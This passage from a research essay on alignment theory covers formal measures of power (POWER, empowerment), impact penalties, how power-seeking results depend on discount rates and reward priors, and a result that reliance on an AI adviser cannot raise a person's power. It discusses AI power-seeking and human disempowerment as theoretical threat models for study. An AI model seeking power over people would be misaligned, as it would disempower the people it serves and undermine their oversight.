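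POWER avoids the problem by dropping the fourth condition, so someone has to choose a scale for each goal's rewards. Heitzig and Potham also drop it, but with a better justification, since the probability of reaching a goal has a natural range from 0 to 1. Another option is to accept that some situations can't be ranked.

**Impact.** Turner once listed standards for impact measures and concluded that no approach met them, but he no longer endorses that way of grading impact measures. Another researcher expects that if a measure prevented every catastrophe without depending on human values, it would leave an AI system unable to do much that is useful. A designer needs a guarantee that a small penalty means little harm, which doesn't require a uniquely correct measure of impact. If someone also proved that a large penalty means serious harm is possible, uniqueness up to constant factors would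 follow, as it did for STARC.

### Reporting results that depend on a choice

A claim that rests on a free choice is true relative to that choice, so it should state the choice. For example, with uniform rewards, the gate that leads through a corridor to nine permanent states has more POWER than the open room when the discount rate is above 0.42. Stating this threshold is more useful than saying only that the gate has more POWER, because readers can judge whether an agent is patient enough for the claim to apply.

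Varying one choice at a time isn't enough. The threshold is 0.42 with uniform rewards, but it falls to about 0.18 if each state has a 10% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise a reward of 0. At a discount rate of 0.3, the gate therefore ranks below the room under one reward distribution and above it under the other. A researcher who tested several discount rates only with uniform rewards would report a threshold that is wrong for an agent with sparse rewards.

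A result can sometimes be proved for every choice at once. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls the prior over rewards the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems and starts without one. Here, a person has at least as much power in one situation as in another if the first is at least as good under every possible utility function. POWER, empowerment and other measures add weights to this order. They can disagree only about situations that the order leaves unranked, such as those of a wealthy person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can.

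As Oberman defines it, the order never ranks two different states of the same model, because a utility function that rewards only being in one of them always favours an agent that is already there. Leaving out the current state, as POWER does, solves this. A lobby with doors to three rooms then has at least as much power as a lobby with doors to only two of them.

Oberman mainly uses the order to compare the same state at different levels of reliance on an AI adviser, which avoids this difficulty. The adviser can only send messages, and the person follows its advice some fraction of the time. Oberman proves that as this fraction rises, the value the person can guarantee, whatever the adviser recommends, stays the same or falls under every utility function. Greater reliance therefore doesn't increase the person's power under any measure that respects the order. The proof assumes that the adviser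 can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, and that the person ignores the advice completely when not following it. Researchers can test these assumptions about people and advisers much more easily than they can test a prior over all possible goals.

This method has a limit, since many comparisons can't be settled for all goals at once. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that power is useful for many final goals has some truth but may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without information about its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controls nearly everything can do nearly anything a weaker agent can, so the usefulness of that much power depends less on the agent's goals.

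A theorem about how to measure power cannot show what a trained system will do, so even a measure that everyone accepted would leave part of the argument about dangerous AI open. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help to achieve many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Agents usually have several goals and may be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one of them.

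### Where more work would help

Funders can use the four diagnoses to decide what kind of work to pay for. Bounties suit precisely stated conjectures, such as the one about the largest redund. For agency, someone first needs to define frames and state a conjecture, which is harder to reward with a prize because nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. For impact, a theorem linking penalties to harm would be more useful than another penalty. For natural latents, the theory is far ahead of the evidence, so experiments on independently trained networks would probably teach us more than a smaller constant in the approximation theorem.

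Funders should also pay people to check proofs, since nobody found the flaw in the first argument about stochastic natural latents until two people outside the original team worked through it.

Researchers shouldn't add conditions just to obtain a uniqueness theorem. Heitzig and Potham considered stricter conditions to narrow down their formula for capability, but thought these would be hard to defend. They made a pragmatic choice instead and said so, which lets a reader who disagrees see exactly what to change.
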